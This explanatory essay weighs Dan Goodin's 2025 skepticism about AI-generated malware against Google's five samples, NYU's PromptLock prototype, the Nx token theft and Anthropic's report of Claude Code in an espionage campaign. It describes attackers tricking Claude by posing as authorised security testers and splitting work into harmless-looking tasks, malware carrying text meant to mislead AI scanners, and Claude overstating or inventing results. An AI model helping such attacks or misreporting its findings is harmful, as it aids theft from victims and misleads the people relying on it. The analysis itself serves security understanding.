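# Dan Goodin's skepticism about AI-generated malware

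## What Goodin argued in November 2025

Dan Goodin is security editor at the technology news site Ars Technica and works from San Francisco, according to *Dan Goodin*, his contributor page at the American radio programme Science Friday. On 5 November 2025 Ars Technica published his article *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work*. He was responding to a report released that day, in which Google's researchers described five pieces of malicious software with AI features and took them as the start of a new phase in computer attacks. Goodin found that the five programs were crude and that ordinary security products could already catch them.

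Most readers saw the news presented differently. Axios ran the headline *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), and Geller's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) also treated the new abilities as established. Goodin complained about "the hype" in his subheading.

Goodin had treated other threats as serious earlier that year. *Dan Goodin*, a list of his articles from early 2025, includes one on flaws in VMware, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine, with a headline describing the threat as "hard to overstate". Another headline from those months is about hackers who use Google's Gemini model to strengthen attacks on Gemini itself, so he had already reported AI as useful to attackers in at least one setting. His complaint in November was about malware, and these samples in particular.

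### The terms

Malware, short for malicious software, is any program written or used to damage a computer, spy on its owner or steal from them. One kind, ransomware, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Another, the credential stealer, collects passwords and access tokens. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, including computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People type requests to them, and other programs can send requests through a connection called an API.

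In AI-written malware, a language model produced all or most of the code before the attack began, and the finished file is ordinary software with no AI in it. Model-calling malware sends requests to a language model while it runs on the victim's machine, for instance to get its next commands, and a human may have written all of its code. *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, the email-security company xorlab's account of a talk at the Black Hat Europe 2025 conference, calls these two types "AI-generated" and "AI-powered" malware.

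The difference matters when counting cases. Analysts often cannot tell whether a model wrote a given file, so they rely on hints, such as the French-language comments in a 2024 sample that xorlab mentions. Malware that calls a model is easier to notice because it has to contact the model. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O’Flaherty (2025) for *AI Autopsy*, a feature on the Google report, that a request to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. He added that such malware is also fragile because it loses its AI functions once the provider disables the access key.

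Companies often use one label for malware developed with AI and malware that uses AI while running. In *AI Malware*, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future uses the term for any malicious software whose core development or running behaviour depends on generative AI, and divides it into five types. One type would carry its own model and run it on the victim's machine, but the company knew of no confirmed example.

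Goodin's headline has a problem of this kind. "AI-developed" suggests AI-written malware, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) presents the five as malware with "novel AI capabilities". The novelty the group's researchers stressed was software that queries a model while running. Their table does not describe any of the five as originally written by a model. One sample, FruitShell, does not call a model but carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools that inspect it. The five samples are therefore mostly evidence about malware that calls a model, and a conclusion about AI-written malware in general needs more evidence.

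In signature detection, analysts find a pattern that identifies a known sample and send that pattern to their customers' machines, where the security product compares files against it. This is quick and takes little computing power, but it can miss a file that nobody has catalogued, and an attacker can sometimes evade it by altering the file slightly. Behavioural detection is based on what a program does, such as encrypting thousands of documents in a few minutes or reading stored passwords. Some products first run a suspicious program inside an isolated virtual machine and watch it there.

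Polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code to evade signature detection, is decades old. xorlab credits Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine, a toolkit from the 1990s, with making the idea popular. According to the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, in Expel's *AI malware*, the industry moved on to behavioural detection because the look of the code is not much use "if someone can just change a couple of bytes".

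Given that history, Goodin's remark that even signatures caught the samples is pointed, because signatures are the defense that malware rewritten by AI should be most able to evade.

### The argument

Goodin's case comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The samples fell far below the standard of professional malware.
2. They were easy to detect, even for products that rely on signatures.
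3. They used methods that defenders had already seen.
4. They had no operational impact, by which Goodin meant that defenders needed no new defences.
5. The companies that present AI malware as a current danger have an interest in doing so, and they play down the caveats in their own reports.

His conclusion is that AI-made malware still has a long way to go before it poses a real-world threat.

The comparison with professional work is the loosest of these. A program can lack features that a paid developer would include, such as a way to survive a restart or spread through a network, and still do a narrow job well enough for its user. The headline's "fail to work" is a much stronger claim. The argument does not depend on it, and a single sample that did its job would refute it.

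Detection is easier to check, but the timing of the check matters. Once a sample is public, every security company can write a signature for it. A good detection score in November 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how the same file would have fared in June, when Google's researchers first identified two of the five. Signatures may well have worked early on anyway. As xorlab points out, the program's startup code and stored prompts stay the same from one victim to the next. Analysts can fingerprint both, whatever the model sends back.

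The claim that the methods were familiar is probably the best supported of the five. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, offers a plausible explanation. It argues that the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's. A language model does not change how Windows stores passwords, for example. Unit 42 had seen no meaningful shift in capabilities from AI-enabled attacks, and xorlab had yet to see AI-written malware introduce a new technique that evades existing detection. Both companies sell protection against attacks, so one might expect them to lean towards alarm, but telling customers that their existing tools still work could also help sales.

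"No operational impact" is the premise most likely to mislead. Google Threat Intelligence Group marked three of the five samples as observed in operations, and reported that APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group, had used one of them against Ukraine. In the everyday sense, a spying tool used during a war could well have an operational impact. Goodin defines the phrase much more narrowly, and by his definition the claim may be true even if the tool stole documents, provided that existing defences could have stopped it.

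However, attacks that need no new defences often do serious harm, because many organisations do not have the old defences in place. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security who called Google's discoveries "pretty minor", told O'Flaherty that large companies still lose months of business because someone phoned a service desk and asked for a password reset. xorlab's reassurance likewise holds only for security tools that are properly configured and maintained. Goodin's premise rules out a new kind of threat, but AI could still increase the number of familiar attacks.

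Goodin's point about motives applied to AI developers as well as security firms. If a company gains from alarm, that is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The motive mainly helps explain why five unimpressive programs made such large headlines. Others in the security industry have made the same complaint. Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" announcements about AI malware and AI attacks between July and November 2025, and found that vendors were quick to claim more than anyone could independently verify.

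Even if all five premises hold, they fall well short of proving the conclusion, because five samples are not a survey. Google's researchers chose the samples for their novel use of AI, so they are a fair test of whether that novelty was worth much. But they are a poor test of AI-written malware, because a competent example might look like any other program and never appear on a list like Google's. Goodin's conclusion is well supported for the kind of malware Google described, but less so for the kind his headline named.

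### The two experts

Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher and one of two specialists Goodin consulted, told him that such threats were developing very slowly, given that the enthusiasm for generative AI was already more than three years old. He said that anyone who had paid programmers for this malware would want a refund, and that the samples were neither a credible threat nor progress towards one.

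The other, a malware expert who asked Goodin to withhold their name, was milder. The expert said AI was helping malware authors do their jobs but wasn't making malware any scarier than usual. The expert added that AI would surely improve, though nobody could say when or by how much.

Beaumont denied that AI-generated malware was moving in a worrying direction, while the unnamed expert assumed it would improve and declined only to say when. The expert also conceded that AI helps malware authors do their jobs. Google Threat Intelligence Group had opened its report by saying that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity gains but were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Goodin's unnamed source was in effect disputing that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains.

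Beaumont had recently been involved in another dispute about AI and malware. The MIT Sloan School of Management had just withdrawn a working paper, written by MIT researchers and executives of the company Safe Security, that linked 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware events to AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and that Hutchins mocked the paper's methods. The episode illustrates Goodin's point about interests, since a security company helped produce the figure.

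Beaumont's own evidence came from incident response, the work of investigating break-ins. In a blog post that Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes, Beaumont wrote that serious response companies all name the same causes: stolen credentials, and attacks on unpatched devices at the edge of a network. "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," Beaumont continued. This is good evidence about how attackers get in, but weaker evidence about who or what wrote the programs they run once inside, because tracing a break-in to a stolen password doesn't show how the ransomware was written. Beaumont's experience fits Goodin's claim that defenders needed nothing new, though it does not settle how much AI-written code was already in circulation.

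### The limits he set

Goodin limited his verdict to the AI-made malware that had surfaced by November 2025. He called developments worth monitoring and said he would watch for AI tools producing previously unknown capabilities. Later events could therefore change his position.

The sign is demanding because it concerns novelty rather than harm. If AI let ten times as many people write working ransomware, all of it of a familiar type, victims would notice, but nothing new would have appeared. Researchers who agreed with much of Goodin's assessment worried about this sort of change. Unit 42 warned against dismissing how much more efficient AI makes attackers, and xorlab named volume as the main risk from AI-written malware, though it had not seen the volume rise.

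John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, accepted that most of what the company had found was experimental. "It's a step forward from hypothetical," he told O'Flaherty, and he predicted that it would soon be "simply practical". Goodin's low opinion of the samples does not refute this forecast, because one would expect early versions to be bad whether the technique was about to mature or stall. Beaumont's remark about three slow years is more relevant to the forecast, but it counts against it only if the pace stays the same.

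Recorded Future proposed a five-level scale that runs from experimenting, where people build prototypes, up to scaling, where AI systems manage whole campaigns without human oversight. It placed nearly all known cases on the lowest three levels, which is consistent with Goodin's verdict. But the scale measures how far attackers have built AI into their operations and, at the top, how little they need people. An AI that ran an attack from start to finish using only well-known techniques would reach the highest level without being the sign Goodin was watching for.

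## Whether the five samples were crude, detectable and harmless

The five programs have little in common except that they appear in the same report. Russian spies used one, and a university laboratory built another. The table summarises what Google Threat Intelligence Group reported about each.

| Sample | What it does | Where AI comes in | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Connects the victim's machine to the attacker's server so that the attacker can run commands on it | Calls no model; carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
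| PromptFlux | Hides behind a fake installer and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders | Contains a function for having Gemini rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Ransomware for Windows and Linux that searches, copies out and encrypts files | A model writes the attack scripts during the run | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Collects documents and system information from Windows machines and sends them to the attacker | A model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, writes the commands | Observed in operations |
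| QuietVault | Steals developers' access tokens for GitHub and npm, where programmers store and share code | Uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

Goodin describes all five samples as "built using generative AI," which, like his headline, misleadingly suggests that AI wrote the malware. PromptLock comes closest to this description because a model writes its attack scripts while it runs, although people wrote the program that requests them. PromptLock's performance is therefore some evidence of how well a model writes malicious code, but FruitShell's performance provides no such evidence.

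### Whether they worked

Of the five samples, PromptFlux best fits the phrase "fail to work". Google's researchers found it in early June 2025 and concluded that, as it stood, it could not compromise a device or network. Its author had switched off the function that would replace the program's code with a new version from Gemini, and had limited how many requests the program could send. In one variant, Gemini would rewrite the whole program every hour, but each new version would still have to carry the same fake installer, access key and rewriting instructions. Xorlab said analysts can fingerprint fixed parts of this kind.

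Gee gave O'Flaherty a blunter reason for doubt, which came from Hutchins: PromptFlux relies on Gemini to supply a method for evading antivirus software, and Gemini has none. This is a good reason to doubt that the model would invent something clever, but a weaker reason to doubt that plain rewriting could work, since a file may only have to look different to get past an old signature. Google's researchers reported no case in which PromptFlux had managed even that.

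PromptSteal is harder to dismiss. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, gave an early public account of it in the alert *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), which calls the program LameHug. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA received reports on 10 July about emails that came from compromised accounts, impersonated ministry officials and targeted executive government bodies. The attached archive held three variants of the program. Google's researchers found that it posed as an image generator. While the user went through the steps of making a picture, it requested commands from the model in the background, ran them and sent the results to the attackers.

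MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, likewise reports that APT28 used the program against targets in Ukraine and that the program sent the files it collected to servers the attackers controlled. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* that CERT-UA had attributed the program to APT28 with only moderate confidence and had not explained why. Google's researchers named the group without that caution, but did not say how many machines the program had reached or what it had taken.

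APT28's program was probably crude. It used an AI model to write commands for listing a computer's hardware, processes and network details and for copying office documents into one folder. Any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. Leaving them to a model kept them out of the file, where an analyst might look for them, but it also meant that a bad answer could make the theft fail. Even so, APT28 kept developing the program. Later samples had better-disguised code and a different way of contacting the attackers' server, which suggests that the earlier versions worked.

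### The ransomware that came from a university

On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines. They had not seen the program used in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The bitcoin address for ransom payments reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, which also suggested that the program was not in criminal use. In a press release on 27 August, ESET nevertheless called the threat "very real" and described a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate.

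Researchers at New York University built the program. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET's researchers found it there without knowing its origin. The company added a correction on 3 September but maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) corrected its story two days later.

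ESET had been wrong about who made PromptLock but right that it was a prototype. Anton Cherepanov, one of the two ESET researchers who analysed it, conceded to ReversingLabs that it posed no serious threat to organisations. Google's researchers also called it a proof of concept in November, yet they listed it under a heading about threat actors and did not mention NYU. Like security companies, the university evidently had something to gain from the attention. Its engineering school, NYU Tandon, then publicised the listing in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* as confirmation that attackers were now creating similar malware.

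In the paper behind the prototype, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, asked whether a model could run a ransomware attack with no human involved once the program was on a machine. The work falls into four stages:

1. The model writes code to survey the computer and list its files.
2. It picks out the files that look sensitive and tries to read them.
3. It chooses whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the code to do so.
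4. It writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files.

After each piece of code runs, the model checks the result and tries again if something went wrong. The team tested this on a Windows computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each machine, and each set had 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. They used two OpenAI models that anyone can download, one with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 120 billion.

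Both models listed nearly every file. The smaller one identified 63 percent of the sensitive files and the larger one 69 percent. Both did much worse on the industrial controller, where the important files were often configuration data rather than private records. The encryption step succeeded in 85 percent of runs and the destruction step in 95 percent. Every run produced a usable ransom note.

The code was sometimes flawed. Raz and colleagues checked the encryption against the published standard for the cipher. The smaller model, which ESET had named as the one in the PromptLock samples, had followed the standard in only one of the eight cases where its code ran. Most of the errors were slight, such as putting bytes in the wrong order, and an attacker could have adjusted the decryption tool to match. In rare cases, a mistake could make the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable. Such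 mistakes are a concern for a criminal who wants to be paid, but they can also make the attack worse for the victim, who may lose files that a ransom payment would otherwise have restored.

The larger model got the cipher right every time, but it often refused to write code for opening the sensitive files, and that step succeeded in only 10 to 40 percent of its runs. The attack could continue without that step, though with a less personal ransom note. Much of the crudeness in PromptLock's encryption therefore came from using the smaller model when a better one was already free to download.

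Raz and colleagues also listed more basic limits. The prototype could not survive a restart, gain higher privileges or spread to other machines, and it had no advanced means of evading detection. They assumed that the attacker was already inside, and did not study how the program would get there or how anyone would negotiate a ransom. PromptLock therefore lacks much of what professional ransomware has, and Goodin's first premise is true of it. But the team left those parts out deliberately to study the rest, so their absence is poor evidence that a model could not have written them. PromptFlux, which came from a suspected criminal, includes ways to survive a restart and to spread.

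### Whether they were easy to detect

Google's researchers published no detection result for any of the five samples. The Cyber Express' *AI Malware Detected in the Wild as Threats Evolve* says they found that the malware was "easily detected", but their report does not contain that finding.

Martin Kraemer, an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, gave O'Flaherty detection figures for two of the samples. Citing VirusTotal, he said more than a third of leading scanners detected PromptLock. More than half detected QuietVault, according to O'Flaherty's article, which gives no figures for FruitShell, PromptFlux or PromptSteal. Kraemer also seems to have mixed up two of the samples. He said Google's researchers had placed PromptLock in a "development and testing phase", but they had used that description for PromptFlux.

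A third is an unimpressive share, since ESET had published digital fingerprints for seven PromptLock samples long before Kraemer spoke, and any company could have added them to its product. On the most natural reading of the figure, more than half of the scanners still missed a famous piece of malware.

Some security companies may not have bothered to add detection for a prototype that nobody had used in an attack. VirusTotal's engines also mostly examine the file itself, whereas a product installed on a computer may catch the same program by its behaviour. And a business usually runs only one or two security products, so whether those products recognise a file matters more than how many scanners do. The VirusTotal shares support the claim that many products recognised these two samples by November 2025, but not the claim that all five were easy to detect.

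They also don't show how the samples fared when they were new. Raz told CyberScoop that PromptLock evaded all the major antivirus vendors when the team uploaded it, although they had not designed it to be stealthy. He may be biased about his own creation, but the claim is believable because the program contained written instructions for a model in place of the usual malicious code, and no analyst had seen it before. As with other malware, signatures worked on PromptLock after somebody had found and reported it.

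Behavioural detection should do better against an unknown program, and an expert who spoke to ReversingLabs about PromptLock said that any behavioural approach would still catch it. Raz and colleagues had reason to be less sure, because they recorded one attack on the test server in which the larger model encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. They saw none of the bulk reading and writing that normally reveals ransomware, and network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes a second. However, they took these measurements in a laboratory sandbox and did not test the program against commercial security products. The program also produced little activity partly because it touched so few files. An attacker who wanted to paralyse a whole company would have to encrypt far more, which would create more activity to detect.

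Sancho suggested that defenders could look for unexpected calls to Gemini, but this would catch fewer of the samples than he implied. He told O'Flaherty that all the samples call Gemini, but PromptSteal contacts a model from the Chinese company Alibaba through Hugging Face, and PromptLock can use a model on the attacker's own server. QuietVault uses whatever AI tools the victim has installed, and on a programmer's computer their traffic would look normal. Because these three programs don't depend on Gemini, Google could not stop them by disabling a Gemini key, the way it stopped PromptFlux.

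Unit 42 provides better evidence for Goodin's skepticism than Google's five samples do. It searched its customers' computers for 405 AI-related samples and found only 12, all of which had set off alerts.

### Harm without new defences

QuietVault is hard to reconcile with "no operational impact" in the everyday sense of the phrase. On 24 August 2025 attackers slipped it into packages of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. This was a supply-chain attack, in which criminals tamper with a product so that its users install the malware themselves. QuietVault collected passwords, tokens and other secrets from developers' machines and posted them in public repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts, where the attackers or anyone else could read them.

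*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for exposed credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which still worked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz put the number of repositories at over 6,700 and GitGuardian at 10,767. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations about the leak, the vast majority said they had not known about it. Even if half the scanners on VirusTotal recognised QuietVault in November, that did not help people who had installed it in August.

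Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes what happened to one victim. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, the plug-in updated itself, and QuietVault stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub account. It found credentials for an automated account that could make changes in the company's cloud systems and had far more permissions than it needed. Less than 72 hours after the token was stolen, the attackers had made themselves administrators. They opened stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal code repositories public. The company noticed after three days and contained the attack quickly.

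QuietVault, a program on Google's list that Goodin grouped with malware that fails to work, contributed to serious damage. A defender of Goodin could reply that AI had very little to do with it. Conventional code inside QuietVault stole the GitHub token, and people using an existing hacking tool carried out the rest of the attack. Google Cloud wrote in the summary of its report that attackers had used language models to automate credential harvesting, but in the detailed account it wrote only that the malware had used the AI tool on the employee's machine to "attempt" a search for files.

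Wiz traced the AI search step by step and found that it mostly failed across all victims. Only about half of the victims had a suitable AI tool installed, and many of those tools lacked working credentials or other settings. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Default restrictions on which folders the tool could read stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's searches. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers kept revising their instructions, and one revision, which presented the search as authorised security testing, led to refusals.

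The AI component of the Nx attack took data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian's count is similar. Of 366 machines on which the malware tried to use an AI tool, 95 produced the requested list of files. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files that the AI searches yielded, compared with more than 2,000 secrets leaked in all. On those figures, AI accounted for roughly one stolen secret in twenty, so the attack would have been almost as bad without it.

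That result also supports Goodin's third premise, that the samples used familiar methods. Recorded Future likewise judged that AI was making attackers' existing methods more powerful without creating fundamentally new ones. MITRE ATT&CK's analysts listed 25 techniques for PromptSteal and filed even its request to the model under an existing heading, two-way communication through a web service. But a catalogue can make new methods look old, because its editors have to file them somewhere. GitGuardian called QuietVault's use of the victim's own AI tools novel, and it does seem to have been new, though it was also the part of the malware that worked worst.

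The attack used familiar methods, so most of Google Cloud's advice afterwards could have appeared years earlier. It told companies to give automated accounts only the permissions they need, use access tokens that expire quickly, and stop packages from running scripts when they install. An automated account with fewer permissions would have blocked the attackers' route to administrator rights, or at least slowed them considerably. The one new recommendation was to watch what AI tools on company machines are doing, with the same suspicion that companies apply to an administrator's command-line tools. By Goodin's own definition, that counts as an operational impact, though a small one.

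## What the companies claimed and how well he answered them

Goodin accused companies of exaggerating the danger from AI-made malware and of playing down the limits that their own researchers had found. Besides Google, his article of 5 November 2025 named four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI develop AI models. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other businesses' computers, and Bugcrowd connects businesses with hackers who have permission to search their systems for flaws. Some of what the four published supports his complaint. Elsewhere they agreed with him, and he misdescribed one of the claims.

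### The claims he cited

The most serious claim came from Anthropic. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller in Britain who developed ransomware with Claude and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic's investigators concluded that the seller did not seem able to write the encryption or evasion code without Claude. They had the forum adverts and had analysed the ransomware, which they judged capable, but they named no victims and gave no sales figures. They also wrote that such tools could get past security products, though they reported no tests against any.

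This is reasonable evidence that a person with little skill can get a model to write ransomware, but very weak evidence that the ransomware hurt anyone. Unlike most of Google's five samples, the ransomware was also written by AI. Goodin treated the case as typical exaggeration, but the poor quality of Google's samples doesn't show that this program was poor too.

The same report describes more substantial cases. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting the model write and run software, to break into networks and steal data for extortion. Anthropic said this potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, with ransom demands that usually ran from $75,000 to $500,000. Claude Code also altered an existing hacking tool to get it past Windows' built-in antivirus, and tried other methods when the first attempts failed. In another case, a Russian-speaking developer's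 malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took the uploads, which came from three countries, as a sign of possible attacks. That may be right, but developers also upload their own code, as the NYU team did with PromptLock.

ConnectWise is a strange example for Goodin to choose, because the post he quoted takes a view very close to his own. He quoted the company's warning that AI was lowering the bar for new attackers, which comes from *The dark side* (2024), a blog post that was almost a year old by then. Just before the warning, the post tells readers that AI-written malware is easy to identify because it is simple, has many explanatory comments and uses function names that describe what the functions do. This reassurance has a weakness, since anyone can delete comments and ConnectWise could only count the AI-written malware that it recognised.

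ConnectWise based the warning itself on a Bugcrowd survey in which 74 percent of hackers agreed that AI had made hacking more accessible to newcomers. Goodin cited the same survey separately, so two of his examples rest on one number. He pointed out that the respondents had selected themselves. The larger problem is that the survey records only what people who hunt for flaws legally think about their own trade. According to Bugcrowd's *71% of Hackers Believe AI Technologies Increase the Value of Hacking* (2024), the respondents were 1,300 people on the company's own platform, and Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2024* (2024) explains that "hackers" here means "the good guys". Criminals may well have had the same experience, but they were not surveyed, and the question was not about malware.

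Goodin also wrote that ConnectWise had cited an OpenAI report in which 20 threat actors used ChatGPT to develop malware. ConnectWise gave no such number, and OpenAI did not make that claim. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) counts more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" that the company had disrupted that year, including fake news sites and spam accounts. Of its 11 case studies, eight are about influence campaigns and other online deception, and three are about hackers:

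- SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, emailed malware to OpenAI's staff, but used ChatGPT for research and scripting.
- CyberAv3ngers, which OpenAI linked to Iran, asked about default passwords for industrial equipment and also wanted help with hiding code.
- Storm-0817, another Iranian group, had ChatGPT debug Android spying software that was still in development. OpenAI called it relatively rudimentary.

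Only Storm-0817 was clearly developing malware with ChatGPT. ConnectWise had used this case, and had passed on the word "rudimentary".

Goodin may have picked up the inflated number from news coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* turned OpenAI's total into "over 20 cyberattacks created with ChatGPT". SoS-VO's *OpenAI Confirms Threat Actors Use ChatGPT to Write Malware*, a summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, described it as more than 20 malicious cyber operations. Wherever he got it, Goodin repeated an inflated number in an article criticizing exaggeration, and this made OpenAI's position look easier to refute than it was.

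Better evidence from OpenAI was available by then. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well and used ChatGPT to refine malware for it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) reports that the company banned accounts that it tied to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The account holders had wanted help with credential stealers, a remote-control program and ways to avoid detection. Neither case shows how much harm followed, but both are about malware and are closer to what Goodin wanted to rebut than a year-old total that mixed hackers with spammers.

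### Where the caveats were

Goodin's main example of a buried caveat was a sentence from Google's report. He wrote that Google's researchers had looked at attackers' use of AI on code for controlling and disguising malware, and had seen no "successful automation or any breakthrough capabilities". The quoted words are genuine, but Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote them about information operations, meaning propaganda campaigns, and the start of the sentence limits it to those.

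The slip is easy to understand because the passage on malware code comes immediately before. There, Google's researchers describe how APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, asked Gemini for technical help with several tools, including a system for controlling infected machines. They don't say how well the help worked. Goodin loses his best quotation, though the lack of a verdict isn't evidence of a breakthrough either.

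Goodin could have used a different statement from Google Threat Intelligence Group's report. The sections on Chinese, North Korean and Iranian hackers repeat that the activity resembled the group's findings from January 2025, when attackers had used Gemini for productivity rather than for novel capabilities. This is consistent with the report's opening claim that attackers had moved beyond productivity, because the opening is about malware that calls a model and the repeated remark is about people asking Gemini for help. Still, a reader who stopped after the opening would get a much more dramatic picture than one who read on.

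Anthropic's August report fits Goodin's complaint too. Its summary says that people with few technical skills have developed ransomware, but doesn't mention that the investigators identified no victims of that ransomware.

OpenAI is an exception because it stated its caveat prominently. The third of five main findings in its executive summary was that it had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware.

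Much of the distortion came later, in the coverage. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* mentioned that PromptFlux was still in development only in the text, not in the headline. The OECD's *AI-Powered Malware Enables Adaptive Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in an international AI incident monitor, describes malware that evades antivirus detection and lists a Tom's Guide headline about malware that is "harder to detect than normal viruses". Google's report had no detection results to support either claim. Some coverage did include the limits, such as ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks*, which reported that the malware efforts seemed to have largely failed.

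So Goodin was right that alarming claims travelled further than their qualifications, but the companies were only partly to blame.

### The Chinese espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, eight days after Google's report, Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to carry out most of a spying campaign. Goodin published an article the next day in which outside researchers questioned how much of the attack AI had done.

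Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers built a system that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to Claude, which scanned the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In its summary post, Anthropic estimated that people made four to six such decisions per campaign and that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers broke into a small number of the targets.

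This campaign tests Goodin's broader view that the companies oversell what AI does for attackers, though strictly it is not a case of AI malware. The attackers used hardly any custom malware, and the model worked from their side rather than from inside a program on the victim's machine.

The percentage is questionable. Anthropic derived it from the volume and pace of requests, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spends two to six hours on a database and a person spends 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did at most about 14 percent of the work in these examples, which is consistent with the published range. But a slower model would appear to do an even larger share, and people may have made the hardest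 decisions in those few minutes. The figure also seems to leave out the labour of building the system.

Anthropic also had to correct its account of the speed. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing, so it is evidence of automation but not of skill.

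Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the story on other grounds. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats a remark he had made to Goodin: he refused to believe that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time. Anthropic had not claimed that success rate, and a model can do 90 percent of the work while failing at most of it. Anthropic says the attackers posed as staff of a legitimate security firm running a defensive test, and that each small task looked harmless by itself. This explains why Claude was willing to help, but not why it would be competent. On competence, Tentler's experience of unreliable models matches what Anthropic found.

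Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic's executive summary called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and Fortune (2025) reported this caveat. The errors also cast some doubt on the 80 to 90 percent figure, because Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate every result carefully, and it is unclear how people could have done so in the few minutes available in its examples. Software may have done some of the checking. An invented password is a nuisance, but a hacker can detect it at once by trying it on the system, so fabrication is probably less of a problem for a hacker than for, say, a lawyer.

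Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints. A security consultant who goes by Kostas T, whom The Stack quotes, rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". This criticism is fair, because without such traces other organisations could not search their own records for the same attackers, and outsiders could not confirm the campaign. Anthropic told the authorities and the affected organisations, which helps them but nobody else.

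It was possible to publish more. OpenAI had printed a web domain and several server paths for Storm-0817 a year earlier, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise. Omitting such details made the November 2025 claims hard to check, but it is not a reason to think that the attack never happened.

Another objection was that the attackers had used ordinary tools. Beaumont said they weren't inventing anything new, and defenders already know how to deal with familiar software. Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary. It described a custom system meant to connect network scanners, password crackers and other free programs rather than add new capabilities. But it concluded that other groups could copy the method quickly because the parts were so easy to get. The disagreement is over whether a threat has to be technically new to matter,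 as it does by Goodin's standard.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the method had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, as it had predicted. However, the company was evaluating its own prediction and could see only the attackers who used Claude.

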